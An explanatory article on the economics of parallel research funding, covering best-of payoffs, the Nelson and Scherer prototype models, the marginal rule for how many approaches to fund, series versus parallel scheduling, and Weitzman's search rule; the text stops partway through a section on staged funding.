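# Funding several research approaches at once: economic models of parallel R&amp;D and portfolio diversity

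## Why several research approaches are funded at once

A funder who wants a technical problem solved often has several approaches to choose from and no reliable way to tell beforehand which will work. An approach here means one technical way of attacking the problem that can be funded separately from the others. The funder can put all the money into one approach, try approaches one after another until one succeeds (which economists call a series strategy), or fund two or more at the same time (a parallel strategy). Choosing a parallel strategy means accepting that some of the money will go to work that fails or turns out to be unnecessary. The research portfolio is the set of approaches under way on a problem, whether one funder pays for them all or many do. Since the late 1950s, economists have modelled how many approaches to fund, in what order, and whether researchers left to themselves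 pick projects that are too alike.

Organisations pursued several research approaches at once before economists modelled the practice. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls that Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for lamp filaments before concentrating on a carbonised one, and that DuPont's chemists made 81 polyamide compounds in the search that led to nylon and carried five into further experiments. In the 1990s the US military paid for pairs of full-scale prototypes before it chose its new fighter aircraft. Nobody has systematic evidence on how common such strategies are, though Scherer sees no reason to think the famous cases are atypical.

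### The best-of payoff

A society that pays for two ways of making the same product will usually adopt the better one and drop the other, whereas an investor who owns two shares collects the return on both. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, therefore write the social payoff from two projects as max{x₁, x₂}, where x₁ and x₂ measure the quality of the two results. This is a best-of payoff, in which results other than the best add nothing.

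Under a best-of payoff, the funder uses only the best result, so greater variance can raise the expected value of a research portfolio, unlike that of a financial portfolio, where returns are added together. Suppose a safe approach yields a result worth 5 for certain, while a risky one yields 10 or 0 with equal chances, so that both are worth 5 on average. A financial investor would expect a total of 10 from either two safe holdings or two risky ones, and would probably prefer the safe pair. For the research funder, two safe approaches give only 5, because the second result adds nothing to the first. Two independent risky approaches give 10 unless both fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so their expected value is 7.5.

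The same reasoning gives the value of adding one approach to others already under way. Dasgupta and Maskin use the identity

max{x₁, x₂} = x₂ + max{x₁ − x₂, 0}.

The last term is the amount by which approach 1 beats approach 2, or zero if it does not. Its average is the marginal value of approach 1, which is how much adding the approach raises the expected value of the portfolio. Suppose a funder already has the safe result worth 5. A second safe approach has a marginal value of zero. The risky approach adds 5 half the time, so its marginal value is 2.5. A long shot that yields 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing has an average result of 4, the lowest of the three, but it adds 15 a fifth of the time, so its marginal value is 3. A funder who ranked approaches by their average results would put the long shot last, even though it is the best of the three to add, before costs.

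Other work on search supports the same conclusion. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem of a searcher who can pay to uncover the reward from each of several uncertain sources and wants the best one. In one of his examples, which the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) retells with boxes, the searcher should open box B first even though box A has a higher expected value, a lower cost and a lower variance. The management researchers Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich write that most organisations in need of an innovation would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 merely good ones. Profits from innovation are very uneven. In the samples that Scherer reviews, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of total profits.

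The best-of payoff is an idealisation. Dasgupta and Maskin admit that they state it "somewhat inaccurately" for the sake of sharpness. Rival discoveries usually differ a little in timing, method or quality. Independent confirmation of a scientific finding also has value, which they set aside as a separate matter. Scherer adds that buyers have different tastes, so two successful products may each serve people whom the other does not. Where later successes have some value, the case for working in parallel is stronger, because a funder loses less when several approaches succeed.

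### The chance that at least one approach works

Many problems can be described more simply, with each approach either succeeding or failing. An approach's success probability is the chance, judged before the work begins, that it will solve the problem. A filament material with a success probability of 0.2 has a one in five chance of making a usable lamp. Two approaches are independent if knowing whether one succeeded would not change the success probability of the other. For a funder who wants cars to travel further on a charge, a new battery chemistry and a lighter car body might be independent approaches.

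With independent approaches the arithmetic is short. If each succeeds with probability p, each fails with probability 1 − p. Independence allows the failure probabilities to be multiplied, so all n approaches fail together with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the funder has at least one success, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of approaches | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
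|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 48.8% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 67.2% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 89.3% | 99.9% |

Each extra approach adds less to the chance of at least one success than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones fail. If each approach succeeds independently with probability p, the nth adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. At p = 0.2, the second approach adds 16 percentage points, the fifth about 8 and the tenth fewer than 3. These gains shrink much more slowly when each approach is unlikely to succeed. At p = 0.05, the tenth approach still adds about 3 points, against 5 for the first. Scherer worked through a case where each trial has a 1 percent chance of success, roughly the situation of chemists screening molecules for a drug. There, 108 simultaneous trials bring the chance of at least one success to only 66 percent.

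All these figures hold only if the approaches are independent, and real approaches often share a weakness. Correlation is the degree to which approaches succeed or fail together. For example, two vaccines that target the same viral protein are correlated if a mutation in that protein would defeat both. For two approaches with the same success probability p and a correlation coefficient ρ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.2, that chance is 36 percent when ρ is 0, 28 percent when ρ is 0.5, and 20 percent when ρ is 1, where the second approach adds nothing. Correlation can also be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin observe that in basic research there is sometimes a single right way to proceed and nobody knows which it is, so the success of one approach rules out the others. If two such approaches each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that one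 succeeds is 40 percent, compared with 36 percent if they were independent.

Correlation also separates useful parallel work from duplication, which is effort spent on a result that another team would have delivered anyway. Dasgupta and Maskin quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who said that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else, almost certainly Linus Pauling, would have done so very soon. By that account, much of what the losing teams spent was duplication. When two different approaches both succeed, one of them was unnecessary, but this does not prove that the funder made a mistake. The funder could not have known at the start that both would work, and each approach was insurance against the other failing. Dasgupta and Maskin do accept one clear reason to fund a single project, which is that a large project may be so much more productive than two small ones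 that concentration outweighs the benefit of diversity.

### RAND and the Air Force

The economics of parallel research began with the development of American weapons. RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, had made its name with systems analysis, the attempt to compare whole future weapon systems on paper and select the best. Its first big attempt went badly. According to Hounshell (1997), a historian of RAND, the analysts looked for the most damage per dollar and recommended a huge fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type to carry atomic bombs, without considering how little fissile material the country had. A few RAND economists came to doubt that any such analysis could allow for technical change. They were equally sceptical of "concurrent engineering", a doctrine popular in parts of the Air Force, under which contractors would order production tools while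 the weapon was still being designed.

One of them, Burton Klein, led a group that collected case histories. *Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) drew on many of the postwar fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing-navigation systems. That same year, with Washington alarmed by Sputnik, Klein argued in *Fortune* that military research needed "more competition, duplication, and 'confusion'". The prevailing view was that the services were wasting money on overlapping projects and needed firmer central planning. Acquisition Talk's *Armen Alchian’s radical proposal for military R&D* (2020) traces Klein's argument to doubts his colleague Armen Alchian had voiced in 1953.

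Klein (1962) made the argument most fully in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*. He observed that an engineer designing a bridge makes the best use of existing information, and the bridge usually turns out as drawn, while fighter aircraft usually do not. Of six then-recent fighter projects, four ended up with different engines than planned, three had different electronics, and only one kept both its intended technology and its intended role. Klein concluded that development is "essentially a learning process" whose purpose is to find out what a new capability will cost and how useful it can be.

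Whether a funder should start several designs depends on how early it can learn which is best. Suppose a system costs $100 million to develop. If the funder learns nothing until it has spent the whole sum, it may as well pick the design with the best expected result, unless it can afford to complete two as insurance. But if spending $15 or $20 million would resolve most of the uncertainty, Klein argued, the funder should act more like a detective eliminating suspects. By his figures, it could take three designs through an early stage at $20 million each, then finish the best one for another $80 million, for a total of $140 million. Completing all three would cost $300 million. Testing three designs before choosing one therefore costs 40 percent more than committing to one untested design, but the funder may recover the extra $40 million if the untested design would have needed expensive fixes.

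Klein's evidence that learning comes early was only suggestive. He had about fifty case studies, which he did not present as a statistical sample. In eight missile programmes, the errors in predicted completion dates fell fairly steadily as work went on, although in one of them the predictions first got worse. Frederic Scherer, then with a rival research project at Harvard, objected in a comment that accompanies Klein's paper that engineers find out early whether a design is feasible but often learn about reliability and running costs only near the end. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical trouble explained less than 30 percent of the overruns in time and cost that his group had studied, and blamed much of the rest on salesmanship, changed orders and bureaucratic delay. Klein wanted much better evidence before he would accept the 30 percent, and pointed out that a decision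 that looks obvious in retrospect may have been far from obvious at the time. Apart from its budgeted costs, parallel work spreads the few first-rate engineers thinly and can give managers more alternatives than they can judge.

The disagreement was about how often parallel work is worthwhile, and Scherer later built models of it himself. Estimating how often, or how many approaches to run, requires a quantitative model. Nelson (1959) provided an early one in a RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He found the case for parallel projects clearest when the Air Force sought a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which alternative was best, and when prototypes were cheap relative to the whole system. RAND's longer abstract of the memorandum adds that a funder in a hurry should run more projects in parallel and spend faster on each. Nelson's better-known 1961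 article includes a fighter aircraft example in which two prototypes cost less, on average, than one.

### What a funder should do and what researchers will do

Klein and Nelson wrote for a single buyer with a budget and the authority to spend it. Most research has no such buyer. Firms, universities and laboratories each choose their own projects while watching what the others do, and nobody chooses the portfolio as a whole. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore ask separately which projects should go ahead and which ones competition will produce.

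Suppose two teams are looking for a solution worth 100 to society. A team that succeeds alone receives the whole 100, and if both succeed, each receives 50. Approach A has a 40 percent chance of success, and approach B has an independent 20 percent chance. Two teams on the same approach succeed or fail together, and all projects cost the same. If both teams choose A, society has a 40 percent chance of a solution and each team expects to earn 20. If one team moves to B, society's chance rises to 52 percent. This split is the efficient portfolio, the set of projects with the greatest expected benefit to society net of cost. But the team that moves would expect to earn only 16, so neither team moves. Two teams on A is the equilibrium portfolio, in which each team does what is best for itself given what the other does. The teams don't split because of an externality, a gain or loss to others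 that the chooser does not count. Here, the externality is the rise in the rival's expected earnings from 20 to 36 when a team moves to B.

If A were at 30 percent instead of 40, a team would earn more by moving to B, and competition alone would produce the efficient split. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that in a broad class of cases researchers choose projects that are too similar, a claim that needs its own derivation and evidence. Whether researchers do this matters even to a funder who controls only a small part of a field's money. The marginal value of an approach depends on what others already fund, so a promising approach that other teams will pursue anyway may be a poor use of the next grant.

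## Deciding how many approaches to fund

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In the fighter example from Nelson's 1961 article, an air force wants a new aircraft and has several designs to choose from. In Scherer's account of the figures, a prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4, the tests show that the design is good, and finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. If the air force has built several prototypes, it finishes a good design if there is one and a poor design otherwise.

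With n prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore

10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ,

and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost with delay priced at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
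| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and quicker than one. The second costs $10 million, but it cuts the risk of being left with a poor design from 60 to 36 percent. Since a poor design costs $50 million more to finish, that saves $12 million on average. A third prototype cuts the risk to 21.6 percent, but this saves only $7.2 million, so an air force that cared only about money would stop at two. Nelson also counted delay, supposing that the air force would pay $1 million to have its aircraft a month sooner. The third prototype saves 4.3 months on average, which brings its total benefit to $11.5 million and makes three the best number.

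Raising the cost of a prototype from $10 million to $13 million would be enough to stop the second one from paying for itself, leaving aside the value of avoiding delay. This fits Nelson's earlier finding that parallel projects suit cases where prototypes are cheap relative to the whole system. The best number of prototypes also depends on the cost of delay. If a month's delay costs less than about $650,000, two are best, and if it costs more than about $2.2 million, the air force should build at least four.

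Scherer objects to putting a fixed price on a month of delay. Waiting deprives the air force of the use of the aircraft, so the calculation should start from the benefits of a finished aircraft. Nelson also left out the option of building prototypes one at a time, which is slower but can be cheaper. Ding and Eliashberg (2002) point out in *Structuring the New Product Development Pipeline* that Nelson's model assumes every approach will eventually succeed. In the model, the air force always gets its fighter, and only the cost and the date are in doubt. For research, this limitation matters more than the other two, because many approaches never work at all.

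### The marginal rule

Suppose that a solution is worth V, that each approach costs c, and that each succeeds independently with probability p. The nth approach raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so on average it adds V times that amount to the value of the portfolio. The funder should add the nth approach as long as

V p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c.

Since each approach adds less than the one before, the funder can stop at the first one that fails the test. In a study of drug development, Ding and Eliashberg prove that the expected net gain has a single peak and give a formula for the number of approaches that reaches it.

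The table applies the rule to a solution worth 100 and approaches that cost 2 each.

| Success probability p | Best number of approaches | Chance that at least one works | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 97% | 86.9 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 94% | 78.2 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 81% | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 60% | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 14 | 35% | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 2% | 0 |

The best number of approaches to fund rises as p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because each approach is less likely to make the next one unnecessary. At lower probabilities it falls again. At p = 0.02, the first approach only breaks even, since it costs 2 and has a 2 percent chance of earning 100, and a second would lose money. Ding and Eliashberg show that the best number peaks when p = 1 − e^(−ec/V), where e is about 2.718. With these values of V and c, that is about 0.053.

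Funders are commonly advised to pursue more parallel paths when uncertainty is greater. Scherer reaches this conclusion, using "uncertainty" to mean a lower chance that any single trial succeeds. In the table, this holds down to a success probability of about 5 percent. Below that, the best number of paths falls as success becomes less likely. "Uncertainty" is an awkward word for a low success probability, because an approach with a 2 percent chance of working is almost certain to fail, which makes its outcome less uncertain than a coin toss. The funder needs to know whether p, the probability that an approach succeeds, is comfortably larger than c/V, the cost of an approach as a share of what a solution is worth.

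A funder who doesn't know p can still use the ratio c/V to limit the number of approaches. The second approach adds V p(1 − p), which is at most V/4, reached when p = 0.5. So if an approach costs more than a quarter of what a solution is worth, the funder should back at most one, as Ding and Eliashberg also found. By the same reasoning, the best number of approaches is never much above 0.37 × V/c, whatever the value of p. When a solution is worth fifty times the cost of an approach, that is about 18.

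Funding a few more or fewer approaches than the best number makes little difference. At p = 0.1, where the best number is 16, funding 12 or 20 reduces the expected net gain by less than 4 percent. Larger errors matter more, and funding too few is somewhat worse than funding too many. Funding 8 reduces the gain by about 17 percent, and funding 24 reduces it by about 11 percent.

### More valuable solutions

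Scherer has studied how the best number of approaches depends on the value of a solution since *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), which covers problems with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. In his calculations, a trial costs $1,000, and a success brings a yearly benefit until year 25, discounted at 6 percent a year. The best number of trials rises steadily with the yearly benefit, which he calls the depth of the benefit stream. In *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market*, Comanor and Scherer (2011) report that 10 to 20 parallel paths are worthwhile when the success probability is 0.2, similar to that of drugs entering clinical trials. At 0.01, up to 200 can be worthwhile if the benefits are large enough and there are that many promising candidates.

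The marginal rule reproduces one of these results. Suppose each trial has a 1 percent chance of success and a success brings $25,000 a year. If all the trials run in the first year and the benefits start in the second, a success is worth about $296,000 today. With V at 296 and c at 1, both in thousands of dollars, the 108th trial is the last that pays for itself, which matches the number Scherer found. If the benefit were $50,000 a year, the best number of trials would be 177.

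Doubling the benefit therefore adds 69 trials in this case, and every further doubling adds about 69 more, because the best number of trials grows with the logarithm of V. At a success probability of 0.2, a doubling adds only about three. This explains another of Scherer's findings, that the best number is more sensitive to the size of the benefits when the chance of success is low. A careful estimate of V therefore matters most when approaches are unlikely to work, because an error of a factor of two can change the plan by dozens of trials. The same error changes it by only a few trials when approaches have a reasonable chance of working.

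Ding and Eliashberg's study of AIDS vaccines shows that when success is fairly likely, the number of approaches worth funding grows much more slowly than the payoff. They estimated that a successful vaccine would be worth $130 million to the firm that developed it and $113.5 billion to the public. Using a model that follows candidates through three phases of clinical trials, they recommended that a firm start with five candidates and a public funder with 34. The public benefit was almost 900 times the firm's but justified only about seven times as many candidates. Ding and Eliashberg took this as evidence that their recommendations would change little even if the estimated returns were far off.

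### Skewed payoffs

The analysis so far has assumed that every success is worth the same amount. In practice a few successes are worth far more than the rest, which strengthens the case for funding more approaches. Compare two kinds of approach that each cost 1 and yield 5 on average. The steady kind yields 10 half the time and otherwise nothing, while the long shot yields 100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. Suppose that only the best result counts. With the steady kind, the funder will probably have a 10 after two or three attempts, and another 10 adds nothing, so under the marginal rule the funder backs three approaches. With long shots, the same rule gives 32 approaches and an expected net gain of about 49, compared with less than 6 for three steady approaches.

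Scherer explored a more realistic version in what he called a dartboard experiment. The board has 100 cells, each with its own payoff, and each funded research project is a dart that lands on a cell at random. He drew the payoffs from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the payoffs follow a bell curve. A typical cell is worth about $1,000, but a few are worth hundreds of thousands. Hitting the same cell again adds nothing. Payoffs from different cells are added together, as they would be for a firm that sells several drugs for different diseases, instead of only the best one counting. Scherer ran 40 experiments with a new set of payoffs each time, varied the number of throws from 5 to 100, and charged up to $12,000 a throw.

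When a throw cost $4,000 or less, the average net payoff was still rising at 100 throws. At $4,000 a throw, someone with perfect aim would have thrown only 29 darts, one for each cell worth more than $4,000. A funder who cannot tell in advance which approaches will succeed has to pay for many poor results to find the good ones.

At higher costs the results became erratic. At $6,000 a throw, the average net payoff peaked at $120,650 with 20 throws and again, higher, at $149,829 with 50. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws did better than 40. Scherer attributed this to the extreme payoffs. The largest payoff on a board was $58,010 in one experiment and $1,065,124 in another, so a result could depend on whether a single dart hit a single cell. Forty experiments were too few to average out this luck, and the 20-throw trials happened to benefit from it. For projects that come close to breaking even,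 he would say only that the best number is somewhere between 15 and 40.

A direct calculation suggests that the erratic peaks came from the simulation, not the underlying problem. The nth throw hits an untouched cell with probability 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, and the true average of Scherer's lognormal distribution is about $14,170 per cell. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from the nth throw, and throwing is worthwhile until that gain falls below the cost of a throw. The best number is therefore 86 throws at $6,000 each and 57 at $8,000, whereas the simulation gave 50 and 20. A real funder has less information than Scherer did, because it sees one board instead of forty and has to guess the distribution from past projects. If those projects include no rare large success, the funder will underestimate the average payoff and run too few trials.

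### When the success probability is unknown

The marginal rule treats p as known, but a funder facing a new problem may not know whether it is easy or hard. Suppose every approach has a 19 percent chance of success if the problem is easy and a 1 percent chance if it is hard, and the two are equally likely. Each approach then has a 10 percent chance overall. With V at 100 and c at 2, a funder who knew that p was 0.1 would back 16 approaches, but here the best number is nine. If eight approaches fail, the problem is probably hard, so another is less likely to succeed than it seemed at the start. This kind of uncertainty calls for fewer approaches because the chances of all of them depend on how hard the problem is.

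Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher who can pay a fixed sum to open a new approach and has limited effort to divide among those already open. An approach may be valid or flawed, and even a valid one takes longer to produce a breakthrough if the problem is hard, so a lack of success could mean that the approach is flawed or that it needs more time. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy never returns to an abandoned approach. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy alternates between opening new approaches and returning to old ones, because repeated failures make it more likely that the old ones needed more time. The researcher should also put more and more effort into existing approaches before opening each new one.

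Comanor and Scherer describe a case in which the US military issued a dozen parallel research contracts to pack transistors into much smaller spaces, and none succeeded. Even if each contract had an independent 10 percent chance of success, there was a 28 percent chance that all twelve would fail, so the result alone does not show that the military chose badly or that the problem was too hard. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which had seen the demand, solved the problem outside the funded portfolio by inventing the integrated circuit.

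### What limits the number

Drug companies run far fewer approaches than would be best under these models. Ding and Eliashberg looked at the leading firm in the race to develop each of seven drugs for chronic conditions. Every firm had taken one or two candidates into the first phase of clinical trials. The best number under the model was two for the heart-rhythm drug and between 11 and 20 for each of the other six. Ding and Eliashberg warn against reading too much into the gap, because the firms may have had limited budgets, lower expectations of the market or too few suitable candidates. Their candidates may also have been likely to fail together, which lowers the best number. The marginal rule assumes that a funder can always buy another approach as good as the last, at the same price, without harming the others, but this is often impossible.

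Fixed costs are one reason to fund fewer approaches. If each approach needs $10 million of equipment before research can start, a funder with $100 million has $80 million left for research if it backs two, $50 million if it backs five, and nothing if it backs ten. The cost of offices and support staff also adds up when projects are slow. Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer attributes that view to these overheads. A funder can detect the problem in project accounts, which will show most of each grant going to setup and overheads and little to experiments.

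Splitting a budget can also leave each team too small to do good work. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled a research group's strength as the sum of its members' individual abilities and the links between pairs of members. Twelve people have 66 possible links in one group but only 18 in three groups of four. The advantage of size tapers off once a group is too large for everyone to work with everyone else. Kenna and Berche fitted the model to British universities' grades in a 2008 national research assessment. Among 45 applied mathematics groups, quality rose with size up to about 12 or 13 people and then levelled off. They put the critical mass, below which a group is vulnerable in the long run, at half that size, or about six people. The critical mass for physics was about 13.

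By these estimates, a funder with money for 36 applied mathematicians would do better to form three groups of twelve than nine groups of four, and would gain little from putting all 36 together. But the evidence is indirect, because the groups studied were university departments, not teams working on a single approach. Good departments also attract more staff, which would produce some of the same pattern. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same theory, acknowledges that several analyses based on citation counts found no evidence of a critical mass.

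The failures of undersized teams are also easy to misread. If a team lacks the people or equipment to run the decisive experiment, its failure reveals little about the approach, but the funder may drop it anyway. A funder can guard against this by asking each team in advance what test would show whether its approach works and whether the grant would cover that test.

Research has increasing returns to scale when doubling a project's resources more than doubles its chance of success. A funder choosing between one approach and two should then always fund only one, but this can also be the better choice without increasing returns. Suppose that half the budget gives an approach a 20 percent chance of success. If the funder splits the budget equally between two independent approaches, the chance that at least one works is 36 percent. Funding a single approach is therefore better if the whole budget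 raises its chance above 36 percent, which is a little less than double. If half the budget gives a 50 percent chance, the threshold is 75 percent, only one and a half times as high. When the chance of success is very low, the threshold is almost exactly double. The best evidence on returns comes from projects that have already grown. If earlier funding increases only modestly improved a project's prospects, the next increase would probably do more good in a different approach.

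Specialists may be scarcer than money. Suppose there are enough first-rate specialists to give each of four approaches a 30 percent chance of success, and that spreading them over more approaches lowers every team's chance in proportion. Four approaches then have a 76 percent chance of at least one success. With eight, each has a 15 percent chance and the chance of at least one success falls to 73 percent, even though the funder pays for four more projects. With V at 100 and c at 2, the marginal rule would still give eight approaches, because it holds each team's chance fixed at 30 percent. Signs of a shortage include the same names appearing in several proposals and new projects recruiting staff from existing ones. When specialists are short, the value of a new project is what it adds to the portfolio minus what the other projects lose.

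## Choosing between running approaches together and trying them in turn

Nelson's fighter example left out the option of building prototypes one at a time. Scherer objects that this series strategy can cost less than any of the parallel ones.

In Scherer's version, the air force builds one prototype and finishes it if the tests show a good design. Otherwise it drops that design and builds another prototype, up to a limit of three, and finishes the third whatever the tests show. It needs a second prototype with probability 0.6 and a third with probability 0.36, so it builds 1.96 prototypes on average. These cost $19.6 million and take 39.2 months. All three designs are poor with probability 0.216, so finishing the aircraft costs, on average, another 0.784 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = $60.8 million and takes another 26.5 months. The totals are $80.4 million and 65.7 months.

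Building three prototypes together costs $10.4 million more on average than trying up to three in turn, but delivers the aircraft 19.2 months sooner. The two plans tie when a month of delay costs about $540,000 ($10.4 million divided by 19.2). At that cost, however, building two prototypes together does slightly better than either. Trying up to three in turn beats every parallel plan only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000.

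The air force could also combine the two strategies by building two prototypes at the same time, and two more only if the first two are both poor.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Two together | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three together | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| Two together, then two more if needed | 83.7 | 51.1 |

Compared with running a single pair, having the option of a second pair saves $4.3 million and adds about nine days. At Nelson's price of $1 million per month of delay, this plan costs $134.8 million in total, while the best purely parallel plan, running three designs together, costs $137.3 million. But the plan with the optional second pair requires four equally promising designs.

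### How large each batch should be

Scherer studied mixed strategies of this kind in 1966. In his main example, each trial has a 5 percent chance of success, and the funder is prepared to run up to 60 trials, which gives about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The funder can run all 60 at once, or run them in batches, one per period, and stop after the first batch that contains a success. The table gives the expected number of trials the funder pays for and the expected number of periods it waits.

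| Schedule | Expected trials | Expected periods |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 at once | 60 | 1 |
| Two batches of 30 | 36.4 | 1.2 |
| Three batches of 20 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Six batches of 10 | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| Six batches of 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 | 23.0 | 2.9 |
| One at a time | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Splitting the trials into two batches saves almost 24 trials on average and adds only a fifth of a period to the expected wait. Going from six batches to one trial at a time saves fewer than five more trials and makes the expected wait eight times as long.

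The uneven schedule is the cheapest way to fit 60 trials into six periods. Its batches grow because the funder is certain to pay for the first batch but pays for the last only if all the earlier ones fail. It costs only 3.3 percent less than six equal batches, and success comes half a period later on average. It suits a funder who has a fixed deadline and gains nothing from finishing early. When Scherer held the average finishing time constant instead, batches that shrank slightly were cheaper in his numerical experiments, though again the saving was small.

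Scherer's 2011 paper lets the funder choose both the total number of trials and their schedule. In his example, each trial has a 1 percent chance of success and the benefit is $25,000 a year. The best one-stage plan runs 108 trials in a single year, while the best two-stage plan runs 87 a year over two years. Adding the second stage raises the chance of eventual success from 66 to 83 percent and the average time from 1 year to 1.42 years. The expected net benefit rises from about $88,000 with one stage to $118,000 with two, $131,000 with three and $139,000 with four. Scherer concludes that a little series scheduling is worthwhile but that its returns diminish quickly.

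His 1966 calculations also showed that the number of trials in the early periods matters far more than the plan for later ones, because the funder may never reach the later periods and can revise the plan if it does. He therefore recommended choosing the best number of trials for this year, then recalculating next year with what the funder has learned.

Delay can also be treated as a cost. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models a designer who knows that exactly one of several candidates is right and pays for each test and each round of waiting. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates, and each test and each round of waiting costs one unit. Testing all ten at once costs 11 units, and testing them one at a time also costs 11 on average. The paper derives a rule that gives batches of four, three, two and one, at an average cost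 of 8.5. Batches should be smaller when tests are more expensive and larger when tests are slower. A new technology that makes tests both cheaper and faster could therefore raise or lower the best batch size. In drug discovery, the fall in cost was the larger change, and firms went from making and testing perhaps five or ten compounds at a time to hundreds or thousands.

### Which approach to try first

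When approaches differ, the funder also has to choose an order. Weitzman solved this problem in 1979 by giving each approach a reservation value, z. If an approach costs c to test and yields an uncertain result x, then z is the solution to

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where E denotes the average over all possible results. If the funder already had a result worth z, testing this approach would only just be worth the cost. The funder should test the approach with the highest z first, then the next highest, and stop once the best result in hand is worth more than the z of every untested approach.

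Suppose that one approach costs 5 and is sure to yield 50, while another costs 5 and has a one in ten chance of yielding 200. For the sure approach, 50 − z = 5, so z is 45. For the long shot, 0.1 × (200 − z) = 5, so z is 150, and the long shot goes first. If it succeeds, the funder stops. Otherwise the funder pays another 5 for the sure 50. The expected net gain is

−5 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × (50 − 5) = 55.5.

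A funder who begins with the sure approach will still want to try the long shot afterwards, because a one-in-ten chance of improving on 50 by 150 is worth 15 and costs 5. That order always requires both tests and yields 55. Starting with the long shot is better because one time in ten the funder avoids the cost of developing the sure approach.

Only results better than z, which are good enough to end the search, affect an approach's place in the order, so it doesn't matter how badly the approach might fail. If every success is worth the same amount V, and an approach succeeds with probability p, the formula reduces to z = V − c/p. The funder should then start with the approach that has the highest probability of success per dollar. For example, an approach with a 10 percent chance of success that costs $1 million comes before one with a 30 percent chance that costs $5 million.

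### Where Weitzman's rule breaks down

Weitzman assumed that the funder tests one approach at a time and can test as many as it likes. In the example, running both tests together also yields 55. Trying the long shot first therefore gains only 0.5 over the parallel strategy, and on average it takes 0.9 periods longer. If a period of delay costs more than about 0.56, the funder should run both at once. If the budget covers only one test, the funder should instead choose the sure approach, which yields a net 45, compared with 15 for the long shot. Weitzman points out that a binding deadline also shifts the best policy towards safer options.

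The funder must also test an approach before adopting it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this assumption and finds that both the order of testing and the stopping rule can change. Suppose the 5 for the sure approach pays only for an inspection, which the funder could skip. The funder would then try the long shot first and, if that failed, adopt the sure approach uninspected, for an expected gain of 60. This example may fit a mature technique, but it does not fit an approach that still needs development.

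Independence is the hardest assumption to relax. If approaches are correlated, a test of one also changes the funder's estimate of the others. Weitzman thought it plausible that the funder should test a correlated approach earlier than its own prospects would justify, but he saw no simple rule for how much earlier. Adam (1999) later recovered part of his result in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showing that reservation values still give the best policy for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search.

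In other cases, the best response to failure is to add a second project while continuing the first. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2014) studies two projects of which exactly one can succeed, such as treatments for a disease that is caused either by a virus or by bacteria. A lab director who begins with the viral treatment and has no success gradually comes to favour the bacterial one. If research is cheap enough, or successes come quickly enough, the director should add the second project rather than switch to it, because failure has by then made the director unsure which treatment is right and running both is the fastest way to find out. If projects are expensive and the director is impatient, the director should run at most one, and give up if it keeps failing.

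### Paying for research in stages

In Weitzman's model, the funder pays for a whole test and then learns the whole result. In practice a funder can often stop an approach partway, as Klein recommended for aircraft designs. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, use a two-stage example to show how much this option can be worth. Suppose a project has an expected benefit of 100, and its two stages cost 20 and 100. A funder that had to commit to both stages at the start would reject the project, because the total cost of 120 exceeds the expected benefit.

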